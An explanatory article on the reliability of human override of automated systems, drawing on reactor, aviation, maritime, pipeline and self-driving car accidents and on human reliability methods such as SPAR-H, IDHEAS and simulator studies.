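# The reliability of human override as a safety backstop for automated systems

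## What is a human override, and when does safety depend on it?

A human override is an action by which a person stops, corrects or replaces what an automated system is doing. Designers allow for one in many systems whose failure could kill people, such as reactors, aircraft, trains and ships, and they often rely on it when they argue that the system is safe enough to run.

A simple case occurred on 25 February 1983 at Salem 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey. During start-up at 12% power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low, and the protection system sent a signal to shut the reactor down. The signal should have opened two circuit breakers. Opening either one would have cut the power that holds up the control rods, and the rods would have dropped into the core and stopped the reaction. Neither breaker opened, and operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according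 to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis of the event, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

The manual shutdown worked because its signal had a second route to the breakers. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, automatic signals went only to an undervoltage attachment, a latch that releases when its coil loses power, and the latch had stuck. The manual signal also went to a separate shunt coil, which opened the breakers.

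The operators at Salem were acting as a backstop, a protection needed only when the normal protections have failed. An occasion that calls for the override is a demand, and an override that does not achieve a safe state in time has failed on demand. There had been an earlier demand at Salem on 22 February, when both breakers also stuck. An operator saw the steam generator levels dropping and shut the reactor down about three seconds after the automatic signal. This quick response hid the fault, and staff restarted the reactor with the same breakers. The NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983) records that they recognised the first failure only on 26 February, when questions from the regulator led them back to a computer printout.

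### Forms of override

Stopping the automation is usually the easiest form of override. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the related example of a crane driver who responds to an alarm. The driver is already engaged in the task, only a few things can go wrong, and the right action is always to stop. Taking over the automation's task is harder because the person has to keep controlling a moving ship or aircraft, for example. In the remaining form, as at Salem, the person takes a protective action that the automation failed to take.

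Overrides also differ in who begins them. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), by the former US accident investigator Barry Strauch, describes an example of each kind, both taken from official investigations. In one, the captain and staff captain of the cruise ship Crown Princess had set the automatic navigation system for the wrong sea state. When alarms warned that the ship's turns had reached the steering limit, they raised the limit, and later they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the ship was swinging more widely. The mate switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators learn to do when automation behaves strangely. His corrections widened the swings until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard.

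A person may also have to take over at a moment nobody chose. A Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until they reached their limit, then sounded an alert and disconnected. The aircraft went into a steep spiral dive, and the pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the sea. Investigators thought the captain would probably have avoided the dive if he had disconnected the autopilot when the engine failed. A handover like this comes with an alert, but the alert may come after the automation has used up the margin for recovery. To override the automation earlier, someone has to notice the trouble while the automation still seems to be working.

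### The chain that every override must complete

Whatever its form, an override has to get through the same steps:

1. The fault shows itself, through an alarm, an instrument or the behaviour of the system.
2. A person notices.
3. The person understands what is wrong.
4. The person chooses an action.
5. The person carries it out.
6. The equipment responds.
7. The system reaches a safe state before harm becomes unavoidable.

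The ONR timeline for safety systems that operators start by hand follows much the same order. It runs from the demand to its indication in the control room, then through detection, diagnosis, planning and action to a safe plant state. The operators must finish acting while there is still time for the safety system to start and do its job.

In accidents, human override has failed at different steps. In June 2009 a Washington Metro train struck a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that faulty track circuit modules had kept the automatic train control system from detecting the stopped train. The approaching train continued at 55 mph until its operator saw the stopped train and applied the emergency brake. Her train was still moving at more than 40 mph when they collided. She noticed the danger, understood it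 and acted, but it became visible too late for braking to prevent the collision.

The pilots of a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in 2013 missed the second step. Their autothrottle, which normally holds airspeed, had switched to a mode that did not. A small visual cue marked the change, with no sound. The pilots recognised the low speed only seconds before the aircraft struck the edge of the runway, too late to recover. Strauch notes that neither they nor their airline's managers and instructors knew the autothrottle could do this.

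An operator who notices a problem must also diagnose it correctly. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms sounded almost at once in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. For more than 17 hours the operators took them for signs of a column separation, a gap in the flow that hilly terrain can cause. The procedure for a column separation is to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, and pushed more oil out through the break. They called in supervisors, who accepted the same diagnosis. An override can therefore make matters worse. The override on the Crown Princess also did, but the failure there came at the fifth step, because the mate made a defensible choice and could not carry it out.

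The override at Salem nearly failed at the sixth step. If the manual signal had gone only to the undervoltage attachment, the same stuck latch could have blocked it even if the operators had done everything right.

An override works only if every step succeeds, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of seven steps succeeds 95% of the time, the override works about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). If any step has no chance of success, the override will fail, however good the training or equipment for the other steps.

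The more often people carry out the steps of an override, the more anyone can learn about these probabilities. A crane driver stops the crane every working day, so the driver stays in practice and failures get noticed. Other overrides are used mostly in simulators, where crews rehearse emergencies that few of them will ever meet, and some have never been used at all. For the most severe reactor accidents, ONR points out that an operator's direct experience will come from emergency exercises and perhaps some sessions on simulators with limited models, and it tells inspectors to treat claims of early action with "considerable caution". Nobody can rehearse the response to a fault that nobody has foreseen. An override that people use routinely can also become one they rarely practise. The airline in the San Francisco crash, for example, told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible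 and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

### Taking credit for a human action

A safety case is the documented argument that a plant or vehicle is safe enough to operate. Taking credit for a human action means counting on it in that argument to lower the estimated risk.

Counting on a human override can greatly lower a risk estimate. In its later analysis of Salem, the NRC put the probability of core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 for each of the two events, given that both breakers had failed. It used a default assumption that operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand one time in ten. This one-in-ten figure is a conditional failure probability, since it applies only once the automation has failed. If the NRC had assumed that the operators would always fail, its estimate would have been ten times higher.

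Regulators attach conditions to such credit. Under ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a safety case may claim an operator's action only if there is enough time, adequate information for diagnosis and suitable training; existing facilities also need written procedures and assurance that staff comply with them. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, a manufacturer may take credit for crew action if the crew can deal with the failure without exceptional skill or strength and without jeopardising other safety tasks. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace appropriate system design. It allows credit for crew action in quantitative assessments but does not currently consider quantitative assessments of crew error feasible, so a numerical safety assessment can rely on a pilot's response without any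 figure for how often pilots get it wrong.

Credit for pilot intervention also lowers the reliability required of the hardware. According to the ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, manufacturers use pilot interventions to move a failure from the class "catastrophic" down to "hazardous", or from "hazardous" to "major". The FAA expects catastrophic failures only about once in a billion flight hours but allows milder ones to happen more often. The committee proposed giving more attention to training when manufacturers take credit for pilots handling a failure with no operational history, a concern that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had illustrated.

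A device credited in a safety analysis may fail, and one that isn't credited may work. Salem's safety analysis relied on the breakers' undervoltage attachments, which stuck; the plant had no preventive maintenance programme for the breakers. The shunt coils, for which the analysis took no credit, opened the breakers. After the event, engineers altered the protection system so that automatic signals would also energise the shunt coils.

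### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why people are an uncertain backstop for automated systems. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers see operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and operators may get little support in doing them. The main ones are monitoring the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

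Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like the novice, and will have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also take over when something is already wrong and the process may need unusual handling, so they should be more skilled and less busy than average. The mate on the Crown Princess was in a very similar position.

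Automation also weakens operators' ability to diagnose faults. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching alone does not provide. Diagnosis also requires knowing the plant's current state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must act quickly on an alarm does not have that time. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained under manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

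Bainbridge also thought that people could not monitor automation reliably. People's attention lapses after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens, so an alarm has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. When the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control, much as the 747's autopilot did two years after she wrote.

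Some of her remedies involved no human takeover. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. This is harder for an aircraft in flight, because something has to stabilise it. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For people who must still take over, she suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that wasn't feasible. Since no simulator can reproduce unknown faults, training should teach general strategies. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment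 in training, because the daily work provides so little practice.

Bainbridge supported this reasoning with other researchers' studies and did not estimate how often takeovers fail. Strauch, who had worked on the investigations of the 747, the Crown Princess and the Michigan pipeline, revisited the reasoning 34 years later and judged the ironies unresolved and unlikely to be resolved soon. Much of his evidence comes from accidents. In New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, pilots failed to monitor their airspeed after leaving it to the autothrottle, in an industry that studies its accident reports closely. Such cases are good evidence of how overrides fail, but not of how often, because successful takeovers are rarely investigated.

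Strauch also reported that accidents had become less frequent. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the most recent fatal one involving a jet was the 2013 crash. Both findings can be true, because the number of accidents from failed overrides depends on how often people have to take over as well as how likely they are to fail each time. If, for illustration, better automation cut the number of takeovers needed from 100 a year to 2, while lost practice raised the probability of failure from 1% to 10%, accidents would fall from one a year to one every five years, even though each person who had to take over would be ten times as likely to fail.

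Companies have been slow to provide the training that Bainbridge thought such people might need. Strauch attributed this largely to money, since training earns no revenue and companies have little reason to do more than regulators require. He cited a 2013 FAA review which found that in many cases pilots taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights.

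## How can its reliability be estimated when it is almost never used?

When a person is the backstop, an accident takes two failures: the automation fails, and then the override fails as well. Engineers estimate the accident rate by multiplying:

accident rate = rate of automation failures × conditional failure probability of the override

If the automation fails once in 100,000 hours and people fail to take over 1 time in 100, there is one accident in 10 million hours. The automation's failure rate is fairly easy to measure. A hundred such machines running around the clock log 876,000 hours a year and have about nine automation failures, so a few years of records give a reasonable estimate. The override's failure probability is much harder to measure because those nine failures a year are also the only times the override is really needed.

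It is also easy to use the wrong probability. An average over drills, routine tasks or all the situations people meet may be very different from the conditional probability in the formula. If the faults that the machine can't handle also confuse people, so that they fail to correct 3 in 10 of them, there will be one accident in about 330,000 hours, which is thirty times the rate originally estimated.

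### Faults that defeat both the machine and the person

A gap that large can arise even when the 1-in-100 average is correct. Suppose one situation in 30 is hard, and people fail in 30% of the hard situations and never in the others. Their average failure probability is 1 in 100. But if the automation also fails only in hard situations, people will fail in 30% of the cases where they have to take over.

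The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *m* be the probability that the machine fails in a given situation, and *h* the probability that the person does. Assume that within any one situation the two failures are independent. Averaged over all situations, the probability that both fail is:

P(both fail) = mean of *m* × mean of *h* + covariance of *m* and *h*

The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for the person too. Multiplying the two average failure rates then underestimates the chance that both fail. If people do best where the machine does worst, the covariance is negative and multiplying overestimates that chance.

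The same problem arises between two pieces of software. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, calls it unrealistic to assume that redundant channels fail independently, even when their designs differ. A similar problem arises when methods of finding software faults are combined. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, the benefit of combining methods depends on both how good each method is and the dependence between them.

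Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this reasoning to cancer screening, where a person reads X-ray films with help from a computer tool. To estimate how often the reader and the tool would fail together, they concentrated on the correlation between their failures, which most work on human reliability leaves out. This correlation can arise partly because some tumours are faint and hard for both to detect, and partly because readers may look less carefully at areas the tool has not marked.

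Misleading instruments are another common cause. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes an experiment on a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway, in which licensed crews lost the water supply to their steam generators, which normally carry heat away from the reactor. Without water, the generators boil dry and the crew must cool the reactor by "bleed and feed" (opening relief valves and pumping in cold water). The procedure required crews to start this when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%.

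In the basic version of the scenario, all ten crews started in time. In a harder version, two of the three level sensors stuck above 12%, so the condition in the procedure never appeared on the instruments, and seven of the ten crews started too late. An automatic system following the same rule with the same sensors would not have started. Two of the three crews that succeeded did so by accident, because they had let the reactor pressure rise, which met a different condition for starting. The third succeeded by recognising that the level readings were false.

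The crews faced other difficulties besides the stuck sensors. They were one operator short, and in the harder version they were also busy trying to restore the water supply by a route that the scenario's designers had made impossible. Even so, an estimate of the override's reliability from the basic version would have been badly wrong for the harder one.

One way to estimate the reliability of human override is to estimate the probability that people fail to handle each kind of automation failure, then weight each estimate by how often that kind occurs. Suppose 90% of automation failures set off a clear alarm and people mishandle 0.2% of them, while the other 10% involve misleading instruments and people mishandle 70%. People would then mishandle about 7% of all automation failures. Nearly all of those cases would involve misleading instruments, so further practice with clear alarms would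 hardly change the overall rate.

### What a clean record can show

An override that has never failed may have had few chances to fail. If its probability of failure on each use is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would make such a record only 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

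A hundred clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so showing that the probability is below 1% then takes about 475 trials. The rule is rough for small numbers of trials, and the exact formula is better there. The two manual shutdowns at Salem both worked, but taken alone they are compatible with a failure probability as high as 78%.

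At nine demands a year, the fleet of a hundred machines would need about 34 years to collect 300 demands. By then its owners would probably have changed the equipment, the procedures and most of the staff, so the early results would come from a different override than the one in use.

Many accident-free hours can still be weak evidence that an override is reliable. In this example, a million hours without an accident would include about ten automation failures. An override that fails one time in five would still have about an 11% chance of succeeding all ten times, so the record would not be enough to reliably distinguish it from one that fails one time in a hundred. If the automation has never failed, the record contains no information about the override.

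An analyst can combine a short record with a prior assumption about the failure probability, but the result remains uncertain. When NRC researchers did this for the Halden results, which included no failures in 14 trials, their 90% range for the failure probability ran from 0.0001 to 0.13.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real demands. Three hundred drills of the same announced fault mostly measure how well crews handle that fault when they expect it. A representative set would contain the faults that defeat the automation, in realistic proportions, and would test crews unannounced during ordinary work, with only their usual recent practice. Even that set would omit unforeseen faults, which may be the most likely to defeat the automation.

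### Estimating from the task: SPAR-H

Because overrides are so rarely needed, nuclear engineers usually estimate the probability of human failure from the features of the task. This is called human reliability analysis, and researchers have developed about fifty methods for it. SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005 as NUREG/CR-6883, is one of the simplest. It covers only the human steps of an override, so an analyst has to add the probability that the equipment fails.

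Supplementary NRC guidance divides a SPAR-H estimate into five steps. The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis, which is working out what is happening and what to do, has a starting failure probability of 0.01. Action, which is carrying out the decision, has a starting probability of 0.001. Under ordinary conditions, a task that involves both has a failure probability of 0.011, close to the 1 in 100 in the example above.

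Next the analyst rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for ordinary conditions. Good conditions can lower the estimate, and bad ones raise it. Missing or misleading instruments, for example, multiply the failure probability by 50. If there is too little time to complete the task, the analyst sets the failure probability to 1.

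The third step is to multiply. With several bad ratings the product can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the manual gives a correction for tasks with three or more negative conditions:

HEP = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

HEP is the human error probability, N is the starting value and C is the product of the multipliers. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by C, which keeps the probability below 1.

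Take an operator under high stress, with little training and a procedure that exists but is poor. All other conditions are ordinary.

| | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value (N) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Little training | × 10 | × 3 |
| Poor procedure | × 5 | × 5 |
| Product of multipliers (C) | 100 | 30 |
| Before correction | 1.0 | 0.030 |
| After correction | 0.50 | 0.029 |

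Adding the two parts gives a failure probability of about 0.53, almost fifty times that of an operator working under ordinary conditions. If people face automation failures under these conditions, the accident formula should use 0.53, even if the same operators fail only 1% of the time in everyday work.

The result depends heavily on the first decision. An analyst who treated the task as pure action, because the operator only has to follow a procedure, would get 0.029. The correction also has an odd effect. Without high stress there would be only two negative conditions, so the correction would not apply, and the diagnosis part would be 0.01 × 50 = 0.50. Adding high stress brings in the correction, and the diagnosis part stays at 0.50.

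In the fourth step, the analyst allows for dependence between actions. Someone who has just misread a situation may well misread it again, so a second attempt is more likely to fail than it would be on its own. SPAR-H has five levels of dependence. At the "high" level, the second action's failure probability rises from P to (1 + P)/2. Two attempts that would each fail 10% of the time on their own then both fail 5.5% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. The last step sets a minimum failure probability, so that a string of favourable ratings cannot produce an absurdly small number.

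The arithmetic is easy to check, but the method's own documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, according to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. An estimate such as 0.53 is best read as a structured judgement that failure is about as likely as success, and its second digit means very little.

### Newer methods and simulator data

The NRC has since developed a family of methods called IDHEAS, partly to reduce the differences between analysts' results. The version for assessing events and plant conditions, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a task into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and coordinating with other teams. The analyst estimates a failure probability for each activity the task requires, and separately calculates the chance that the crew does everything correctly but runs out of time.

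IDHEAS-ECA also combines conditions differently. The familiarity of the scenario, the completeness and reliability of the information, and the complexity of the task set the base probability. Seventeen other conditions modify it, and their effects are added, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. Under the additive rule, the weights of 2, 10 and 5 from the SPAR-H example would multiply the base value by 15 (1 + 1 + 9 + 4) instead of 100. IDHEAS-ECA uses different weights, but the comparison illustrates how much the result depends on the combination rule. A laboratory review for the NRC examined the basis for the additive rule by surveying other methods and research on how several conditions together affect human performance.

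Analysts also need better data, and simulators can provide more of it than real emergencies. SACADA, an NRC programme, collects results from licensed crews' routine simulator training. Instructors record how crews performed on each part of a scenario and what made it difficult. HuREX, developed at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, is a framework for extracting errors from simulator records. Researchers count the times operators had to do a certain type of task, such as reading a value or operating a control, and the times they got it wrong.

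Calculating a failure rate requires counting opportunities for error as well as errors, which accident reports rarely allow. Pooling results across crews and plants can produce hundreds of trials, more than one plant would ever collect. But the resulting estimates are firmest for common tasks in familiar scenarios. To estimate the response to a rare fault, an analyst still has to assume that the parts of the response work as they do in other situations, and that the surprise of a real emergency does not change the result too much.

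### How well the methods predicted real crews

The Halden experiment tested such predictions. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 analyses of how crews would perform on 15 tasks. The analysts worked without knowing the results, and the experimenters scored the crews without knowing the predictions. Fourteen crews took part, but simulator problems left usable results from only ten in the scenarios with lost water supply.

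Taken together, the predictions mostly followed the observed order of difficulty in the scenarios with a ruptured steam generator tube, but individual analyses often got the order wrong. Even after the NRC researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the remaining estimates could differ by as much as a factor of 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios and by about a factor of 10 in those with lost water supply. No method was consistently cautious, so an analyst could not ensure a safe upper estimate by choosing a particular method.

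Many methods underestimated the probability that crews would fail the hardest tasks. One task gave crews five minutes to notice a leaking relief valve while the procedure directed their attention elsewhere. All seven crews who faced it failed. A team using ASEP, another simplified method, had predicted a failure probability of 0.025. In the task with the stuck level sensors, which seven of ten crews failed, most predictions were above 0.1, but many were still too low.

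The error often came from assuming that a crew with a procedure no longer has to think. The ASEP team left diagnosis out of its tube-rupture analysis because it assumed crews would have diagnosed the problem once they entered the procedures. But the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they worked through the steps. In the basic version of the scenario, only one crew in 14 exceeded the time limit for identifying and isolating the ruptured steam generator. When a steam line had also broken and the usual radiation readings were missing, half the crews exceeded it.

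Two teams using SPAR-H reached different conclusions from the same manual. One treated most tasks as pure action and was too optimistic about the hard ones. It also counted the misleading instruments as "complexity", which has a maximum multiplier of 5. The other team counted them under the design of displays and controls, where the maximum is 50, and was not too optimistic about the hardest tasks. According to the NRC, the guidance supported both choices.

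Some predictions erred in the other direction. All seven crews that started bleed and feed too late to keep the steam generators from drying out still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams had expected the first failure to make a second much more likely, and the ASEP team put the chance of a second failure after the first at 31.2%. The NRC researchers considered such estimates pessimistic and suggested that new information can help a crew recover, as it did here when the false readings became more obvious. However, seven successes are weak evidence about the exact probability of failure, since by the usual 95% test they rule out only values above about 35%.

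A second experiment, reported by Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, assigned each of four methods to at least two teams to try to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. This time the analysts could visit the plant, interview its trainers and watch a crew in the simulator. Their estimates still differed significantly, but less than in the Halden study, and in most cases the analysts gave higher failure probabilities to the harder tasks. Results from SPAR-H teams agreed with one another less than those from ASEP teams.

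Forester and colleagues found that teams with similar estimates sometimes expected different difficulties, or disagreed about whether diagnosis or action would cause the failure. The cause matters to a plant trying to fix the problem, because better training in diagnosis will not help an operator who cannot reach a valve in time. Some analysts had also taken part in the Halden study, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

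Only four crews took part in the American experiment. Even if all four succeed at a task, the failure probability could be over 50%, so the results cannot confirm a prediction of 1% or 0.1%. Both experiments support using these methods to find what would make an override difficult, and roughly which overrides are harder, more than they support trusting a particular small probability. An analyst can allow for this uncertainty by repeating the accident calculation with a failure probability ten times higher and checking whether the system still looks safe enough.

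### The process industry's limit on credit

Chemical plants and refineries commonly handle this uncertainty by limiting how reliable they assume an operator to be. Their engineers often use layer of protection analysis, in which they list the protections between an initial fault and an accident and multiply their failure probabilities. They usually assign a failure probability of 0.1 to an operator responding to an alarm, though some guidance allows 0.01 for simple actions with ample time. The NRC also used 0.1 as its default for manual shutdown at Salem.

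The limit applies to the whole response, including the equipment the operator relies on. Suppose the sensor and alarm fail on 5% of demands, the operator on 2%, and the valve the operator must close on 3%. The response would then fail on almost 10% of demands, and on about 8% even if the operator never failed. Alarms usually pass through the plant's ordinary control system. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, does not allow a claim that such a system fails on fewer than 10% of demands unless engineers build it to the requirements for safety equipment.

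A limit also reduces the error caused by an unnoticed correlation. For the automation that fails once in 100,000 hours, an engineer who assumes a 1% override failure will predict one accident in 10 million hours. If the true figure is 30%, that prediction is wrong by a factor of thirty. With a limit of 0.1, the prediction is one accident in a million hours, which is wrong by a factor of three. If the plant needs the lower accident rate, the engineer has to get the remaining factor of ten from another safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown with its own sensor.

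The figure of 0.1 is a convention and can be too optimistic. Seven of ten trained crews failed when their level sensors stuck, which no general limit would have predicted. The credit therefore comes with conditions much like those ONR sets for reactors, and the alarm must also be independent of the fault that caused the problem. If one sensor both controls a tank's level and triggers the alarm, its failure can cause an overflow and keep the alarm silent, so the operator should get no credit for responding to the alarm.

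## Is there enough time for a person to respond?

A person can notice a problem, understand it and choose the right action, but still be too late. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble until the harm occurs. The time required is the time it takes the person and the equipment to notice, decide, act and bring the system to safety. The override fails if the time required is longer than the time available. For a car heading towards an obstacle, the time available ends at the collision, because braking counts as part of the time required.

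In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car was travelling at about 45 mph when its sensors detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her or predicted her path. The designers had left emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking down until about one second before impact.

At 45 mph a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who saw the pedestrian immediately, took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard (at 0.7 g) would have stopped within about 60 metres. In the dark, a driver would probably have seen her later than the sensors did, but would still have had some time to spare. When the operator looked up, the car was about 20 metres away and needed almost 30 metres to stop, so even an instant reaction would have been too late to stop it before it reached her.

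### Why comparing averages is not enough

The time available for an override and the time needed to complete it both vary from one demand to the next. A fault may develop quickly or slowly, and the person may be watching the right display or doing something else. Suppose 8, 15 or 30 seconds are available, and the person and equipment need 5, 10 or 20 seconds. The table gives the probability of each combination if the two times are independent.

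| Time required | 8 s available (10%) | 15 s available (60%) | 30 s available (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s (70%) | 7% | 42% | 21% |
| 10 s (25%) | 2.5%, too late | 15% | 7.5% |
| 20 s (5%) | 0.5%, too late | 3%, too late | 1.5% |

On average there are 18.8 seconds available and only 7 required, but the override is too late in 6% of cases.

The share of responses that are too late also depends on which response times occur with which available times, even if neither distribution changes. If every response of 10 or 20 seconds happened when 30 seconds were available, none would be too late. If instead all the 20-second responses happened when only 8 seconds were available, and the other 8-second cases needed 10 seconds, 10% would be too late.

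In general, if *A* is the time available and *R* the time required, the buffer is *B* = *A* − *R*, and the override is too late whenever *B* is negative. The variance of the buffer is:

Var(*B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*R*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *R*)

If people hurry when time is short, their response time has a positive covariance with the time available. This narrows the spread of the buffer between the two and usually reduces the number of late responses. A fault that develops quickly and is also confusing lowers the covariance, because people have less time but take longer to respond.

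### Measuring how often a procedure finishes too late

Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, propose a certification requirement that a procedure finish too late in no more than 0.1% of cases. For each hazard, a manufacturer would have to establish the range of times available and show that the procedure fits within it across a range of scenarios. The share of late cases for the override in the table is sixty times this limit.

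Trials alone could rarely show that a procedure meets the limit, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take about 3,000 trials without a late response. *Analyzing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) Using Model-Based Systems Engineering Diagrams* (Bashatah, Sherry and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses simulation. It breaks a procedure into single actions and gives each one a distribution of times, based on how often people perform the action and how clear its cue is. A computer then runs the procedure many times, drawing a random time for each action from its distribution. In one illustration, 23% of the runs finished too late. A designer who gets such a result would change the procedure or the displays and run the model again.

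Their distributions suggest that an action can take much longer when people rarely perform it. When a cue is in view and easy to see but its wording does not match the required action, the model's average time is 0.7 seconds for an action that people perform every day. For one they perform once a year or less, the average is about 157 seconds and the maximum is 350. An override that depends on even one such rare action could take several minutes.

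An estimate as small as a 0.1% chance of a late response depends heavily on the slowest responses, which are the hardest to measure. Bashatah and colleagues use triangular distributions, which have a fixed maximum, so their model can never produce a response slower than that. The estimate also leaves out responses that are on time but wrong. If a crew finishes late in 0.1% of cases and does the wrong thing in 5% of the others, the override fails in about 5.1% of cases.

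The limit is also the same no matter how often the automation fails. If the automation fails once in 100,000 hours, a 0.1% chance of responding too late would lead to an accident about once in 100 million hours, even if pilots never make a mistake. That is ten times as often as the FAA expects catastrophic aircraft failures to happen.

Sherry and Bashatah also examined 48 road accidents to see whether the driver could have intervened in time. The vehicles had automated features, although in one example the only active feature was a forward collision warning. Thirteen accidents lacked usable data, in some cases because the driver never tried to intervene. Ten of the remaining 35 were rear-end collisions. The drivers could have avoided three of these by braking harder. In the other seven, stopping in time would have required decelerating at more than 0.7 g, which Sherry and Bashatah treated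 as impossible.

Slower driving or an earlier warning might have helped in those seven cases, but more practice at braking would not have. Like the accidents Strauch described, these cases cannot show how often drivers run out of time.

### The response times in aircraft certification

Aircraft manufacturers have long used fixed response times to test what happens when an autopilot fails. Engineers introduce a fault, and the test pilot has to wait before correcting it. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the wait has two parts, the first of which is the time the pilot needs to recognise the failure. If the autopilot suddenly drives a control to its limit, the manufacturer should normally allow at least one second for recognition and has to justify anything shorter.

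The second part is reaction time, which starts at recognition. It is three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, and one second in manoeuvring flight and on approach. In the final phase of landing, below about 80 feet, manufacturers may assume the pilot reacts at once. The usual total is therefore at least four seconds in cruise and two on approach. Sherry and Bashatah list the three-second and one-second figures as recognition times in one place, but in the FAA's circular they come after recognition.

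Slow failures have no standard recognition time. The manufacturer has to agree with the FAA on what a pilot would notice, such as an altitude alert. The FAA acknowledges that a sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant period unless the aircraft has a bank angle alert.

In *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965), the first circular to explain the three-second delay, the FAA noted that it had already accepted the delay in certification programmes. Those programmes had used an accelerometer or other instruments to determine when the aircraft responded to the fault. Pilots have no such instruments in normal operations, so the FAA based the delay on the pilot's recognition of the malfunction. It considered three seconds reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and autopilot at all times. The FAA kept the same delay in *AC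 25.1329-1A* (1968).

The delay makes the test harder. After waiting, the pilot has to recover without overloading the aircraft, flying too fast or making a dangerous manoeuvre. Passing the test shows that the aircraft can still be recovered after the delay, but not that an airline pilot would start the recovery that soon.

Manufacturers appear to have assumed that pilots would respond within seconds, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international team's review of the aircraft's certification. One such assumption concerned MCAS, software that could move the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. If a pilot responded to a false activation within four seconds, the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree, which was not expected to be hard to overcome. If the pilot took eight seconds, it would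 move twice as far.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's times. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while a pilot on a routine passenger flight doesn't expect one. Under the 1965 circular, nobody was to tell the pilot in an approach test when the fault would occur, but a pilot who knows the purpose of the flight still expects something to go wrong. The reviewers also doubted that airline pilots still watch a reliable autopilot as closely as the 1960s guidance assumed.

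Measured response times are often longer. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024) describes flight simulations from the early 1980s in which pilots took two to three seconds to detect an alert that needed immediate action, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin doing it. In total, 8 to 11 seconds passed before the aircraft could start to recover.

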